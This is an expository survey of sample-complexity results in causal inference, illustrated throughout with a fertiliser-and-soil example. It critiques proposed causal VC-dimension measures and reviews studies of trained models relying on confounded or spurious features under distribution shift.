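The condition can hold for yields in tonnes if they are normally distributed. Suppose the chance that farmers fertilise a plot is always between 0.1 and 0.9, whatever its yield would be. Their choices can then make one normal curve look like another only where their heights differ by a factor of less than nine. For curves with means of 4 and 5 tonnes and a standard deviation of 1 tonne, the factor exceeds nine above 6.7 tonnes and below 2.3, so we can tell from the extreme yields which curve is right.

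About 5% of yields fall in those ranges, which is enough for estimation. For means of 4 and 4.1 tonnes, however, the ranges begin about 22 standard deviations from the mean, and fewer than one plot in 10¹⁰⁰ would fall there. Cai and colleagues therefore use a stricter condition for estimation, which requires a certain share of the probability to lie where the curves differ this much. The sample size they need grows with the inverse square of that share. This means the effect of fertiliser can be identifiable in theory even when no conceivable survey could estimate it precisely. The approach also assumes that the far tails of the yield distribution are exactly normal, and Cai and colleagues note that nobody can test such assumptions with the observed data.

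Assumptions of this kind look more useful when overlap fails but nothing is hidden. If an agency fertilises every plot with less than 2.7% soil carbon and no others, no carbon level has both fertilised and unfertilised plots. Cai and colleagues show that the average effect is still identified if expected yield, with and without fertiliser, is a polynomial function of carbon, because a polynomial known on one side of the cutoff is also known on the other. The estimate therefore depends on each polynomial holding on the side where there are no data to check it.

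### Known graphs and known adjustment sets

Other results start with more causal knowledge. *Learning and Sampling of Atomic Interventions from Observations* (Bhattacharyya, Gayen and colleagues, 2020) assumes that the researcher knows the whole causal graph, including which variables share hidden causes. *Efficient inference of interventional distributions* (Bhattacharyya, Gayen and colleagues, 2021) extends this to interventions on several variables at once. *Probably approximately correct high-dimensional causal effect estimation given a valid adjustment set* (Choo, Squires and colleagues, 2024) needs only a list of recorded variables sufficient to remove confounding.

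| Result | What the researcher must know | Main cost in samples |
|---|---|---|
| Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2020 | The causal graph, for one intervened variable | Number of variables; rare combinations of values |
| Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2021 | The causal graph, for several intervened variables | The same, with rare combinations costing more |
| Choo and colleagues | A valid adjustment set | Number of combinations of values in the set |

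The 2020 paper uses an earlier result about when a graph identifies the effects of setting X. The result requires that no chain of hidden common causes connect X to any variable that X directly affects. If fertiliser affects yield and unrecorded soil affects both, the graph fails this requirement, but recording soil fixes the problem.

The method then learns the whole distribution that the intervention would produce, to within a total variation distance of ε. Let v be the number of recorded variables, q the number of values each can take, d the largest number of direct causes of any variable, and k the size of the largest group linked by hidden common causes. The required sample is about

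q^(2kd) · v / (αᵏ · ε²),

up to logarithmic factors. Here α is a lower limit on the probability of every combination of values among the variables in X's group and their direct causes. On the confounded farm with soil recorded, the rarest combinations of soil and fertiliser each cover 5% of the plots.

The required sample size grows only in proportion to v, the number of variables. Going from 3 yes-or-no variables to 30 raises the number of possible records from 8 to about a billion, but if the other quantities stay the same, the method needs only ten times as many examples, because the graph lets it estimate each variable from a few others. A matching lower bound shows that growth in proportion to v is unavoidable in the worst case.

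A small example from the proof shows why rare combinations require large samples. In farm terms, half the plots are rich, and farmers usually fertilise only those, but they depart from this habit on a fraction α of the land. The chance of a high yield is 1/2 on the plots that follow the habit, and either 1/2 + ε or 1/2 − ε on the exceptions. Only the exceptions help distinguish these two possibilities, and about 1/ε² of them are needed, so the survey must cover about 1/(αε²) plots.

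The number of samples needed rises steeply with the number of variables that someone sets. If no hidden causes link the variables, the 1/α in the formula becomes 1/α² in the 2021 bound for setting two variables, an increase from 20 to 400 when α = 0.05. The 2021 paper also gives an efficient method for describing what happens to all the remaining variables together. But an efficient method for calculating probabilities for any chosen subset of them would also yield fast randomised algorithms for a large family of problems believed to be hard. This is true even if nobody intervenes, so the difficulty comes from handling large distributions, not causation.

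Choo and colleagues do without the graph. Given a valid adjustment set, they estimate the chance of the outcome among treated cases for each combination of values in the set, then weight these estimates by how common the combinations are. To get within ε of the interventional probability, this takes about

K/(εα) + 1/(ε²α) + K/ε²

examples, times logarithmic factors. K is the number of combinations, and α is now the smallest chance of the treatment within any of them. For the farm, with K = 2, α = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, the sum is 5,200. With 20 yes-or-no variables in the adjustment set K is about a million, and the sum is about 630 million.

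Some of this growth is unavoidable. Zeng, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Causal inference with high-dimensional discrete covariates*, prove that with K categories and n examples, the worst-case squared error in estimating the average effect is at least of order K²/(n²·log²n) + 1/n. Ignoring the logarithm, the first term is small only if n is large compared with K. They also study structure that can help, such as an effect that is the same in every category.

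Choo and colleagues look for a smaller adjustment set inside the given one. Suppose ten features of a field's history influence whether a farmer fertilises it, but affect yield only through soil carbon. If all the variables are yes-or-no, adjusting for the ten features and carbon means 2,048 combinations, while adjusting for carbon alone means two and removes the confounding just as well. Their algorithm finds such sets by testing which variables are independent. Testing takes fewer samples than estimating, because the number it needs grows with the square root of K.

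The tests also allow approximate independence. If, given the remaining variables, the treatment is independent of the dropped ones to within ε, dropping them changes the answer by at most ε/α. This small bias can be worth accepting if it greatly reduces sampling error. But every step assumes that the original list was valid. If soil was missing from it, these tests would not reveal the omission.

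### Where ordinary capacity comes back

When a study records many characteristics, researchers rarely make a separate estimate for every combination. They assume that some rule of limited complexity relates the characteristics to the treatment or the outcome, and fit it to the data. The possible rules form a hypothesis class, so its capacity matters again.

The *propensity score* e(x) is the chance that a plot with recorded characteristics x was fertilised. Learning it is an ordinary prediction problem, because the survey records whether the farmer fertilised each plot. Cai and colleagues measure how rich the class of possible propensity scores is by its *fat-shattering dimension*, a counterpart of VC dimension for rules that output numbers. This dimension is the size of the largest set of points on which the rules can go above or below chosen levels, by at least a given margin, in every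 possible pattern.

If no hidden variable confounds the comparison and e(x) always lies between c and 1 − c, the average effect can be estimated to within ε from a sample of order

(B² / (c⁴ε²)) · (fat-shattering dimension · log(B/(c²ε)) + log(1/δ)),

where B limits the size of the outcomes. The formula resembles the VC bound for noisy labels, with a rich class again requiring more data. But the capacity here belongs to the rules that describe how farmers choose plots, not to those that predict yield.

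The factor 1/c⁴ comes from the way the estimate uses the propensity score. Each fertilised plot counts with weight 1/e(x), so that the fertilised poor plots, with weight 10, stand in for all the poor plots. On the confounded farm this gives the right share of high yields if everyone used fertiliser:

0.39375/0.9 + 0.00625/0.1 = 0.4375 + 0.0625 = 0.5.

Small errors in the score matter most where the score is small. For example, if the researcher estimates the poor plots' score as 0.05 instead of 0.1, their weight doubles and the answer rises to 0.5625.

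A better formula reduces the effect of these errors by starting from a predicted yield for each plot and using the weights only to correct the prediction errors. Suppose the estimated score for poor plots is 0.09 instead of 0.1, and the predicted chance of a high yield on a fertilised poor plot is 0.145 instead of 0.125. Weighting alone would overstate that chance by 0.014, and prediction alone by 0.02. The combined formula is off by 0.002, because its error is proportional to the product of the two mistakes.

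Foster and Syrgkanis (2019) develop this into a general theory in *Orthogonal Statistical Learning*. Their procedure fits the nuisance functions on half the data and the causal answer on the other half, using any learning method for each. If the loss function satisfies Neyman orthogonality, as the combined formula does, errors in the nuisance functions have only a second-order effect on the answer. When the answer has a simple form, those errors only need to shrink like n^(−1/4), much slower than the usual n^(−1/2). The nuisance functions can therefore come from rich classes such as neural networks, and existing generalisation bounds give their error rates.

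Wei and colleagues express the gain in terms of overlap. Their general theorem requires each nuisance error to be at most of order αε, while the orthogonal method allows errors of order √(αε). When α and ε are both 0.1, these limits are 0.01 and 0.1. Ignoring constants, an error that shrinks like n^(−1/4) reaches 0.01 after about 100 million examples and 0.1 after 10,000. The lower bound from weak overlap stays the same, because orthogonality reduces how accurately the nuisance functions must be learned but does not add fertilised poor plots to the data.

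Low capacity reduces the number of samples needed for estimation, but it doesn't make the causal assumption any more likely to be true. In the survey without a soil column, the propensity score has no characteristics to depend on, so it is 0.5 for every plot. The class to be learned could hardly be smaller, but the weighted estimate still converges to 0.6 in the confounded case.

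## Can a count of causal-graph edges replace VC dimension?

Counting the arrows in a causal graph seems like a natural replacement for VC dimension, because arrows describe causes, unlike the VC dimension of a class of prediction rules. Tamim's *Causal Computational Asymmetry* proposes such a count, d_c(G), as part of a method for learning causal graphs. The post uses the example of fertiliser and soil to explain the February 2026 paper that objected to VC dimension.

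The count d_c(G) is the number of edges in the *minimal I-map* of the causal graph G, meaning the sparsest graph that implies no false independence. Suppose rain and fertiliser both affect yield but are independent of each other. The graph has two edges, one from rain to yield and one from fertiliser to yield. Removing either edge would falsely imply that yield is independent of that cause, so d_c is 2.

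Textbooks usually call an I-map minimal if removing any single edge would stop it being an I-map, even if it isn't the sparsest one. A three-edge graph with arrows from yield to rain, yield to fertiliser and rain to fertiliser also meets this definition, because among plots with equal yields, the drier ones are more likely to have had fertiliser. The paper's claim that all minimal I-maps imply the same independences is therefore wrong under the textbook definition.

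The bound concerns an agent that acts repeatedly and collects rewards, such as an agency that decides each season which plots to fertilise. With probability at least 1 − δ, the agent's policy comes within ε of the best one if the number of observations satisfies

n ≥ C · τ_mix · d_c · log(d_c/δ) · (1 − γ)⁻³ · ε⁻².

The mixing time τ_mix is roughly the number of steps before the agent's situation no longer depends on where it started. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The factor (1 − γ)⁻³ grows quickly with γ, from 1,000 at γ = 0.9 to a million at γ = 0.99. For one-off decisions about independent plots, γ is 0 and τ_mix is 1, so only the edge count, the two tolerances and the constant C remain.

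The paper makes three assumptions:

- **Markov condition:** given its direct causes, each variable is independent of everything it does not affect.
- **Faithfulness:** no independence arises by coincidence, for example because two effects cancel exactly.
- **Ergodic exploration:** the agent's behaviour settles into the same long-run pattern from any starting point.

### The edge count on the farm

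When soil is hidden, the survey has two variables, fertiliser and yield, which are correlated in both the direct and the confounded case. A graph without an edge would imply that they are independent, so the sparsest I-map has one edge and d_c is 1 in both cases. With ε and δ at 5%, the bound requires about 1,200 · C plots either way.

We could instead count edges in the true causal graph of the two recorded variables. In the confounded case, this graph has no edges because neither variable affects the other. A graph with no edges implies that the variables are independent, but they are dependent in the survey data, so the Markov condition fails. The theorem's assumptions therefore exclude the confounded case, and we cannot tell from the survey whether those assumptions hold.

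With soil recorded, the direct case still has one edge, because soil affects neither fertiliser nor yield. The confounded case has two, from soil to fertiliser and from soil to yield, and the bound rises to about 2,950 · C plots. But researchers no longer need the count to tell the cases apart, because they can do so by adjusting for soil.

A causal graph with two edges can also describe fertiliser that works. Suppose farmers prefer to fertilise rich soil, but only fertiliser raises yields. The graph is then soil → fertiliser → yield, and fertiliser could have an effect of 0.6, compared with 0 in the confounded case.

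### What the bound leaves out

The bound omits quantities that any sufficient sample size must depend on. Suppose a lottery gives fertiliser to a fraction α of independent plots. Half the unfertilised plots have high yields, and either 70% or 30% of the fertilised plots do. The graph has one edge and meets the paper's assumptions for every α between 0 and 1, so the bound implies that about 1,200 · C plots should be enough to find a policy within 0.05 of the best.

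But if α is small enough, a sample of that size will probably contain no fertilised plots. The agency then has to choose without knowing whether fertiliser helps or harms, and any policy it picks falls at least 0.1 short of the best in one of the two situations. So no fixed C works for every α, whereas identification strength depends on α.

Counting edges also understates how much there is to learn when one variable has many causes. Twenty yes-or-no causes of yield add only 20 edges, but they have about a million combinations of values, a problem that large adjustment sets share.

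The paper nevertheless equates d_c(G) with a "causal VC dimension" for *additive noise models*, in which an effect is a function of its causes plus independent noise. Defining a VC dimension requires a class of rules, points for the rules to label, and a meaning for the labels. The proof specifies none of these, although it refers to the independences in a graph. "Causal VC dimension" cannot mean the ordinary VC dimension of the prediction rules, because a single edge can stand for any function. For example, the sine-wave rules mentioned earlier need only one edge but have infinite VC dimension.

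### Training speed as a clue to direction

An edge count is the same whichever way the arrows point, so Tamim adds a method for orienting them. It trains one neural network to predict Y from X and another to predict X from Y, and counts the training steps until each network's error on held-out data falls below 0.05. If the network that predicts Y from X needs fewer steps, the method labels X as the cause of Y.

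The method assumes that Y = f(X) + noise, with noise independent of X. This excludes the confounded case, where soil's contribution to yield is part of the noise and is correlated with fertiliser use. The method can return "X causes Y" or "Y causes X", but not "neither". On the farm survey it could not distinguish even those two, because swapping fertiliser and yield leaves the table of four probabilities unchanged. Both networks would have the same problem.

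Tamim tested the method on simulated data, using six combinations of network and training algorithm with five random starts each:

| Relationship | Correct directions out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Y = sin(X) + noise | 30 |
| Y = e^(0.5X) + noise | 30 |
| Y = X³ + noise, original units | 6 |
| Y = X³ + noise, standardised | 26 or 23 |
| Y = 2X + noise | 0 |

Standardising means rescaling each variable to mean 0 and variance 1. Without it, X³ has a variance of 15 when X has a variance of 1. To get an error below 0.05, the forward network must then explain 99.7% of the variance and the reverse network only 95%, so the reverse network usually wins. The post gives both 26 and 23 as the standardised result. In the linear case, the noise is normal and the two directions are symmetric, so no method could tell them apart from the data alone.

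The theory also requires f to be one-to-one, which the sine is not over the whole range of a normal variable. For Y = X², which is also not one-to-one, the reported results conflict. Y does not determine the sign of X, so the best prediction of X is always zero. According to the post, the reverse network learns this within 25 steps and finishes first, and the post corrects the paper's apparent score of 30 out of 30 to a systematic failure. But always predicting zero gives a standardised error of 1, twenty times the threshold, so the reverse network should never finish under the stated stopping rule.

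Tamim reports 96% accuracy on the Tübingen pairs, a benchmark of 108 real pairs of variables with known causal directions, such as altitude and temperature. Always giving the more common answer scores 72.2%, and an older method based on additive noise scores 63%. The 96% figure comes from a single choice of error threshold and step limit, and its sensitivity to these settings is unknown, according to the post.

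Most pairs had scores near zero, meaning the two networks took about equally long. If neither network can explain 95% of the variance, both stop at the limit of 10,000 steps and tie. The accuracy may therefore depend heavily on how the method breaks ties. Even perfect accuracy would not show that the method can detect a hidden common cause, because the benchmark tests only whether it can identify which variable in a pair is the cause.

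### Gaps in the proof

The proof that training is faster in the causal direction starts with a reverse network, which predicts X from Y, that has not yet found the best prediction. The network's remaining error is a function of Y, and the proof assumes that every non-constant function of Y is correlated with Y. This is false, because Y² is uncorrelated with Y if Y is symmetric about zero. The post itself uses a variable and its square as an example of related quantities that can be uncorrelated.

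The comparison is also uneven because the reverse network is imperfect and the forward one is perfect. An imperfect forward network's errors are generally correlated with its input too, and a perfect reverse network's errors are uncorrelated with Y.

The next step is the claim that the lowest achievable error is higher in the reverse direction. The proof shows only that the reverse error is below 1, and the claim is not true in general. Suppose X is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, and Y = X + X³/3 plus noise with a small variance s². The variance of Y is about 0.483, so the lowest standardised error in the forward direction is s²/0.483 ≈ 2.07s².

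In the reverse direction, we divide a small error in Y by the slope of the curve, 1 + X², to get the error in X. The average of s²/(1 + X²)² is 0.643s², and dividing by the variance of X, 1/3, gives 1.93s². If the threshold lies between the forward and reverse values, only the reverse network can reach it.

The last step assumes that gradient descent has the same rate constant in both directions, which is part of what needs proving. Training may still be faster in the causal direction for many relationships, as the exponential example suggests, but the theorem does not establish when.

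Tamim tested the full graph-learning method on one simulated system of three variables, with an arrow between every pair. The method produced a spurious edge at six of seven penalty settings. An acyclic graph on three variables can have at most three edges, so the spurious edge must be an arrow pointing the wrong way, which d_c cannot detect.

### A VC dimension for causal graphs

*Reinterpreting causal discovery as the task of predicting unobserved joint statistics* (Janzing, Faller and Vankadara, 2023) defines a VC dimension for causal models. Each data point is a set of variables, and its label is a statistical property of that set, such as whether two variables are independent given a third. A causal graph implies a label for every set, so it acts as a prediction rule, and a collection of graphs is a hypothesis class with a VC dimension in the usual sense.

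Such predictions are useful when nobody has recorded all the variables together. Suppose one data set gives a correlation of 0.8 between rainfall and soil moisture, and another gives 0.5 between soil moisture and yield. From these figures alone, the correlation between rainfall and yield could be anywhere from −0.12 to 0.92. If the variables are normally distributed and form the chain rainfall → soil moisture → yield, it must be 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, a prediction that a new survey can check.

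Chains also provide a small example class. Suppose each pair of variables is labeled only by the sign of its correlation, and the chain can have any order of variables and any signs along it. Each variable then has a sign, and two variables correlate positively if their signs match and negatively if they don't. Three variables form three pairs, which could be labeled in eight ways, but at least two of the three signs must match, so the correlations cannot all be negative. The class can label any two pairs in all four ways but cannot label all three in all eight ways, so its VC dimension is 2. For n variables, Janzing and colleagues show that the VC dimension is at most n, although the number of pairs grows like n²/2.

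They also bound the VC dimension for predicting whether variables are independent. For all acyclic graphs on n variables, it is at most n·log₂n + n(n − 1)/2, or about 5,600 for 100 variables. For *polytrees*, graphs in which at most one route connects any two variables, it is at most n(log₂n + 1), or about 760 for 100 variables.

The usual kind of VC bound then applies. If h is the VC dimension and the researcher tests k randomly drawn sets, then with probability at least 1 − η the expected error on new sets exceeds the training error by at most

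2·√( (h·(ln(2k/h) + 1) + ln(9/η)) / k ).

For polytrees on 100 variables with η = 0.1, reducing this margin to 0.2 takes about 644,000 tests, but there are only 485,100 ways to choose two variables and a third to condition on. With 1,000 variables, less than 2% of the possible tests are enough. Janzing and colleagues say the bound becomes useful at about 50 variables, but they appear to require only that the quantity under the square root be 0.1, which leaves a margin of 0.63.

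Janzing and colleagues argue that the VC dimension for causal direction is at most n − 1 for n variables, but their argument needs a correction. They label an ordered pair (A, B) 1 if A affects B, directly or through other variables, and 0 otherwise. They reason that any n pairs must include a loop, and causes cannot run all the way round a loop. This works if 0 always means that B affects A, but their definition also gives the label 0 to pairs with no effect in either direction.

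With two possible causes and two possible effects, for example, each of the four links can be present or absent independently of the others. The graphs therefore produce all 16 labelings of the four pairs, so the class shatters four pairs, more than the stated limit of 3. With ten of each, it shatters 100 pairs, compared with a stated limit of 19.

Janzing and colleagues ran simulations in which they built graphs from some of the tests and then checked them on all the tests. One simulation used the PC algorithm, a standard method that infers a graph from independence tests, on systems of 20, 40 and 100 variables. Another fitted polytrees to pairwise tests for direct causes among 20 variables. The difference between the error on the tests used and on all tests tended to shrink as the number of tests grew.

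This agrees with the theory but does not test the bound closely. The researchers multiplied the bound by 0.6 in one plot and by 0.2 in the other to make the curves easier to compare. The PC algorithm also chooses its tests in sequence instead of at random, so the theorem does not strictly cover it. In the polytree simulation, the VC dimension is at most 19, because a polytree on 20 variables has at most 19 links. Even testing all 380 ordered pairs would leave a margin of 0.99 at η = 0.1.

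The approach can also describe interventions. On the farm, we can add a variable for the agency's orders, with the values "fertilise", "do not fertilise" and "no order". Fertiliser affects yield if yield depends on the order. The value is "no order" throughout the survey, so the direct and confounded graphs make the same predictions about everything the survey can test. They differ on whether orders and yields are related. The VC bound does not cover that question because it applies only to sets drawn in the same way as the training sets.

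Janzing and colleagues acknowledge a milder form of this problem. They concede that the available data sets are not a random selection and that they have no formal answer to this objection. The bound would apply if an agency ran trials on a random selection from a long list of farm inputs, such as lime, seed and fertiliser, and used a causal graph to predict the results of the remaining trials. Each trial would count as a single example, however many plots it used.

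### How many bits do observations leave out?

Emadi's *causal description gap* measures the missing causal knowledge directly. It is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that computes all the answers about interventions from the observational distribution and the number of variables. No algorithm can compute this length in general. But if N different sets of answers are compatible with the same observations, at least one of them needs about log₂N bits.

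A version based on probabilities avoids the approximation. If the researcher considers the direct and confounded cases equally likely, the farm survey leaves exactly one bit of uncertainty, and recording soil reduces this to zero. Like identification strength, the measure depends on which causal models the researcher considers possible, so it measures the ambiguity without resolving it.

The gap can be much larger than an edge count suggests. In the two-layer network described earlier, with 100 possible links, the gap is about 100 bits for most choices of links. Without interventions, all 21 variables always have the same value. A graph then needs at least 20 edges to avoid implying a false independence, and a tree with 20 edges is enough, so an edge count based on the observations is 20 for all 2¹⁰⁰ networks.

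The gap also determines how many interventions the network requires. Each intervention, meaning a choice of which variables to set and to what values, reveals at most ten bits, one for each variable in the second layer. The ten interventions mentioned earlier are therefore the fewest that can guarantee finding every link.

If we assume faithfulness, independent noise and that every combination of values can occur, the worst-case gap falls to roughly log₂(n!) bits, the information needed to put n variables in order (about 65 bits for 21 variables). Knowing the graph as well reduces the gap to a fixed number of bits, unless there are hidden common causes.

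Emadi proves this last point with a construction we can restate using two farms. Farmers fertilise half the plots on each farm. "Helped" plots have high yields only with fertiliser, and "harmed" plots have high yields only without it. On the remaining plots, fertiliser doesn't affect whether the yield is high or low.

| | Unfertilised plots | Fertilised plots |
|---|---|---|
| Farm A | half always low, half always high | half helped, half harmed |
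| Farm B | half always high, half helped | half helped, half always low |

On both farms, half the fertilised plots and half the unfertilised plots have high yields, so the surveys look the same. If farmers fertilised every plot, the share of high yields would be 50% on farm A and 75% on farm B. If they fertilised none, it would be 50% and 25%. Fertiliser therefore has no effect on the share on farm A and raises it by 50 percentage points on farm B.

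The two farms also have the same causal graph, with an arrow from fertiliser to yield and a hidden common cause of both, so no measure computed from the graph and the survey can tell them apart. With ten independent pairs of variables like this one, a researcher who knew the exact observational distribution and the whole graph would still lack ten bits of information, one for each pair.

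## Do trained models rely on confounded patterns, and do capacity measures predict it?

Trained image classifiers have relied on patterns that predict a label without causing it. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a 2019 study of a model that learned to detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Many of the X-rays of collapsed lungs also showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after making the diagnosis. The model relied on the tube, so it could miss an untreated collapsed lung. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a skin lesion classifier that relied on the ink doctors had drawn around lesions they thought were cancerous.

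The tube and the ink are consequences of a diagnosis rather than common causes, but the hospital that took an X-ray is a confounder in the strict sense. Hospitals differ in equipment, which affects how the image looks, and in patients, which affects how many have the disease. A model can therefore predict disease partly by recognising the hospital. Citing a 2018 study of pneumonia detection, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) warn in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that a model trained at one hospital may do poorly at another.

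Location plays the same role in animal photographs, because it affects both the background and which animals appear. A classifier that has mostly seen cows on grass and camels on sand may call a cow on sand a camel. *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches* (2023) gives the similar example of wolves and snow.

Researchers can also plant such a pattern. In *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021), models trained in the standard way relied completely on a planted correlation when it was extremely strong. When the researchers reversed the correlation in the test data, the models did worse than chance, as the fertiliser rule did after the subsidy for poor land.

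Later models have the same problem. Salaudeen and colleagues trained 1,800 chest X-ray classifiers and found that those with better overall accuracy did worse on patients with certain conditions, including some that affect the lining of the lungs.

### Same training, same accuracy, different errors

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many predictors that are about equally accurate on held-out data. Their simplest example is an epidemic model with two unknowns, the infection rate β and the number of days D a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only this difference. It is 0.2 per day both when β = 0.3 and D = 10 and when β = 0.7 and D = 2, so these two versions of the model fit the early data equally well. But at the peak, 30% of the population is infectious in the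 first version and 4.5% in the second.

To look for the same problem in image classifiers, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 networks of one design, ResNet-50, on the ImageNet photographs. The networks differed only in the random seed, which sets arbitrary details such as the starting weights. The researchers also took BiT, a larger network already trained on another huge image collection, and trained 30 copies further on ImageNet with different seeds and starting values for the new weights. They then tested all the networks on corrupted photographs and on ObjectNet, a collection that shows familiar objects in unusual settings. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation between networks in brackets, in percentage points:

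| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, unchanged | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| ImageNet, pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| ImageNet, altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| ImageNet, altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 networks' accuracy varied over twenty times as much on pixelated images as on unchanged ones. A network's accuracy on unchanged images did not reliably predict its accuracy on the corrupted ones. The increase in variation was smaller on ObjectNet, where the standard deviation was about twice as large as on unchanged images for ResNet-50 and five times as large for BiT.

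Underspecification also affected how far language models relied on gender stereotypes. The researchers trained BERT, a language model with 340 million parameters, five times from scratch, then trained each copy 20 separate times to judge how similar two sentences are. The resulting 100 models were about equally good at the task. To test for stereotypes, they checked whether each model rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and did the same for other professions. The correlation between these preferences and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the models, and was only weakly related to accuracy on the similarity task.

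Medical models showed similar differences. The performance of ten networks for detecting diabetic eye disease, which differed only in their random seeds, varied more on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test set. Two of them gave equally well-calibrated probabilities for the four familiar cameras but not for the new one.

These experiments are a practical version of the perfectly matched farm, where the soil rule and the fertiliser rule fit the survey equally well. D'Amour and colleagues attribute such failures to missing combinations of features in the training data, a lack of *positivity* (also called overlap).

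They distinguish this from a *structural* failure, in which the most accurate rule on the training distribution has to use the misleading feature. The original farm survey is an example because it doesn't record soil. The skin-lesion model is another, since doctors may have based their ink marks on information that the photograph doesn't show. Retraining with a new seed should reproduce a structural failure, so the variation between seeds points to underspecification, although both problems can occur together.

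### Do capacity measures predict error after a shift?

VC dimension cannot explain why one of the 50 ResNet-50 networks handles pixelated images better than another. All 50 share a hypothesis class and a training set, and their held-out errors are almost identical, so their VC bounds are almost identical too. Measures that depend on the trained weights could differ between the networks, but the experiment did not test any.

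D'Amour and colleagues also found this kind of variation in linear models. They built 1,000 models that predict pressure inside the eye from genetic variants. Many variants are so closely correlated that they carry nearly the same information, so the researchers grouped them into clusters and gave each model one randomly chosen variant per cluster. Every model therefore had the same number of genetic inputs. The models did about equally well on British participants, but their errors varied far more on participants the researchers classed as non-British. The rank correlation between the models' results in the two groups was only 0.135, where 1 would mean the same order in both.

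VC dimension also fails to predict reliance on confounded patterns when architectures differ. BiT is a deeper and wider network than ResNet-50, so it almost certainly has the higher VC dimension, yet pixelation lowered its accuracy by 31 percentage points and ResNet-50's by 56. BiT had also trained on far more images, so its size may not be the reason. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, cite theory and experiments from other settings in which having more parameters made networks rely more on misleading features.

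Barsbey and colleagues studied compressibility, which is closer to a measure of the capacity a trained network uses. If a network still works without many of its units, it was probably using only part of its nominal capacity. The researchers removed 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of a network, and added up the fractions of its accuracy that remained at each step. For example, a drop in accuracy from 80% to 60% at one step adds 0.75 to the total.

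One of the data sets consists of images with two digits. The label is the left digit, but the right digit is brighter and matches the label in all but 2.5% of the training images. In the test images, the two digits are unrelated. Networks trained with a larger learning rate, which changes the weights more at each training step, were better at using the correct digit and more compressible. The same result appeared on several other data sets and types of network.

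The researchers trace part of the effect to the exceptional 2.5% of images, on which a network that reads the bright digit makes confident mistakes. These mistakes strongly influence training because the usual logarithmic loss is about five times as large when the network gives the correct answer a probability of 1% as when it gives it 40%.

This is encouraging for training, but it does not show that compressibility can predict failure. The learning rate could improve both compressibility and robustness without either predicting the other. The compressibility score also uses accuracy on test data with the misleading correlation removed, and anyone with such data could measure the error after the shift directly.

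Because of the exceptions in the training data, reading the bright digit gives 2.5% training error, while reading the correct digit can give none. The data therefore favour the correct rule, and the learning rate affects whether training finds it.

### Accuracy on the line

Held-out accuracy is often a good guide to how models will rank after a shift in the data. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared many models on original and changed data, including new versions of ImageNet, satellite images and wildlife photographs. Models that were more accurate on the original data were usually more accurate on the changed data, and plotting the two accuracies against each other gave points close to a line. This relationship held across architectures, training set sizes and training times, and was tighter than domain adaptation theory would suggest.

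The name describes the ranking of models, not the size of their errors. Every model can lose 30 points of accuracy and still be on the line. The farm shows when the ranking survives. Suppose the survey records soil, and compare the accuracy of three rules in the confounded case:

| Rule | First region | Second region | Subsidy for poor land |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict a high yield | 50% | 50% | 50% |
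| Fertiliser means high yield | 80% | 57.5% | 20% |
| Rich soil means high yield | 87.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% |

In the second region, farmers still prefer rich soil, but less strongly, and the three rules keep the same order of accuracy. After the subsidy, the fertiliser rule becomes less accurate than the constant rule. Models can therefore rely on a confounded pattern and still show accuracy on the line, provided the pattern weakens without reversing.

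Miller and colleagues themselves report exceptions, including some artificial image corruptions and a data set of tissue samples from different hospitals. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Lin and colleagues, 2022) discusses a large study by Wenzel and colleagues in which the line appeared on only some data sets. On some others, models with similar accuracy on the original data differed widely on the new data, as would happen with underspecification.

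Label errors can also break the positive correlation between accuracy on the original distribution and accuracy on a new one. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that noisy labels combined with irrelevant features can be enough to make the correlation negative. To fit mislabeled examples, a network has to tell them apart from correctly labeled ones, and it can use irrelevant features to do so. Using these features may lower accuracy only slightly on the original distribution but more on a new one.

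### Causal features on sixteen tasks

If causal relationships are more stable than other correlations, a model that uses only causes should lose less accuracy in a new setting. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested this on 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, training 42,000 models for the main comparison. Each data set covered several environments, and they held some out for testing.

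They sorted the features using published research and expert advice. In the diabetes task, the *causal* features included education and former smoking. A wider *arguably causal* set added features such as obesity, which can lead to diabetes but can also result from its treatment. High blood pressure counted as *anti-causal* because diabetes raises the risk of it.

Models that used every feature had the best accuracy in both the original and new environments on all 16 tasks, within statistical error. They also lost significantly less accuracy than the causal models in 7 tasks. In the five tasks with anti-causal features, adding those features to the causal ones improved accuracy in the new environments, even though models that used only anti-causal features sometimes did very badly there. Invariance methods did no better than ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features.

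The causal models were less accurate partly because they had so little information. To predict deaths in hospital, they could use only 5 of 7,491 features, and in 7 of the 16 tasks they mostly predicted the more common label. The wider, arguably causal set is a fairer comparison, but restricting models to it brought no clear gain in stability. In 15 tasks, their loss of accuracy in the new environments was indistinguishable from that of models using the full set.

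Misclassified features are unlikely to explain the result. Nastl and Hardt dropped causal features one at a time, added others to the arguably causal set, and tried 500 random subsets for each task. Almost none of these variations beat the full set. The exception was in predicting whether students would answer a question correctly, where removing the feature for the skill being tested improved accuracy in new environments. That feature is almost certainly a cause, so the exception is not evidence that causal features predict better in new environments.

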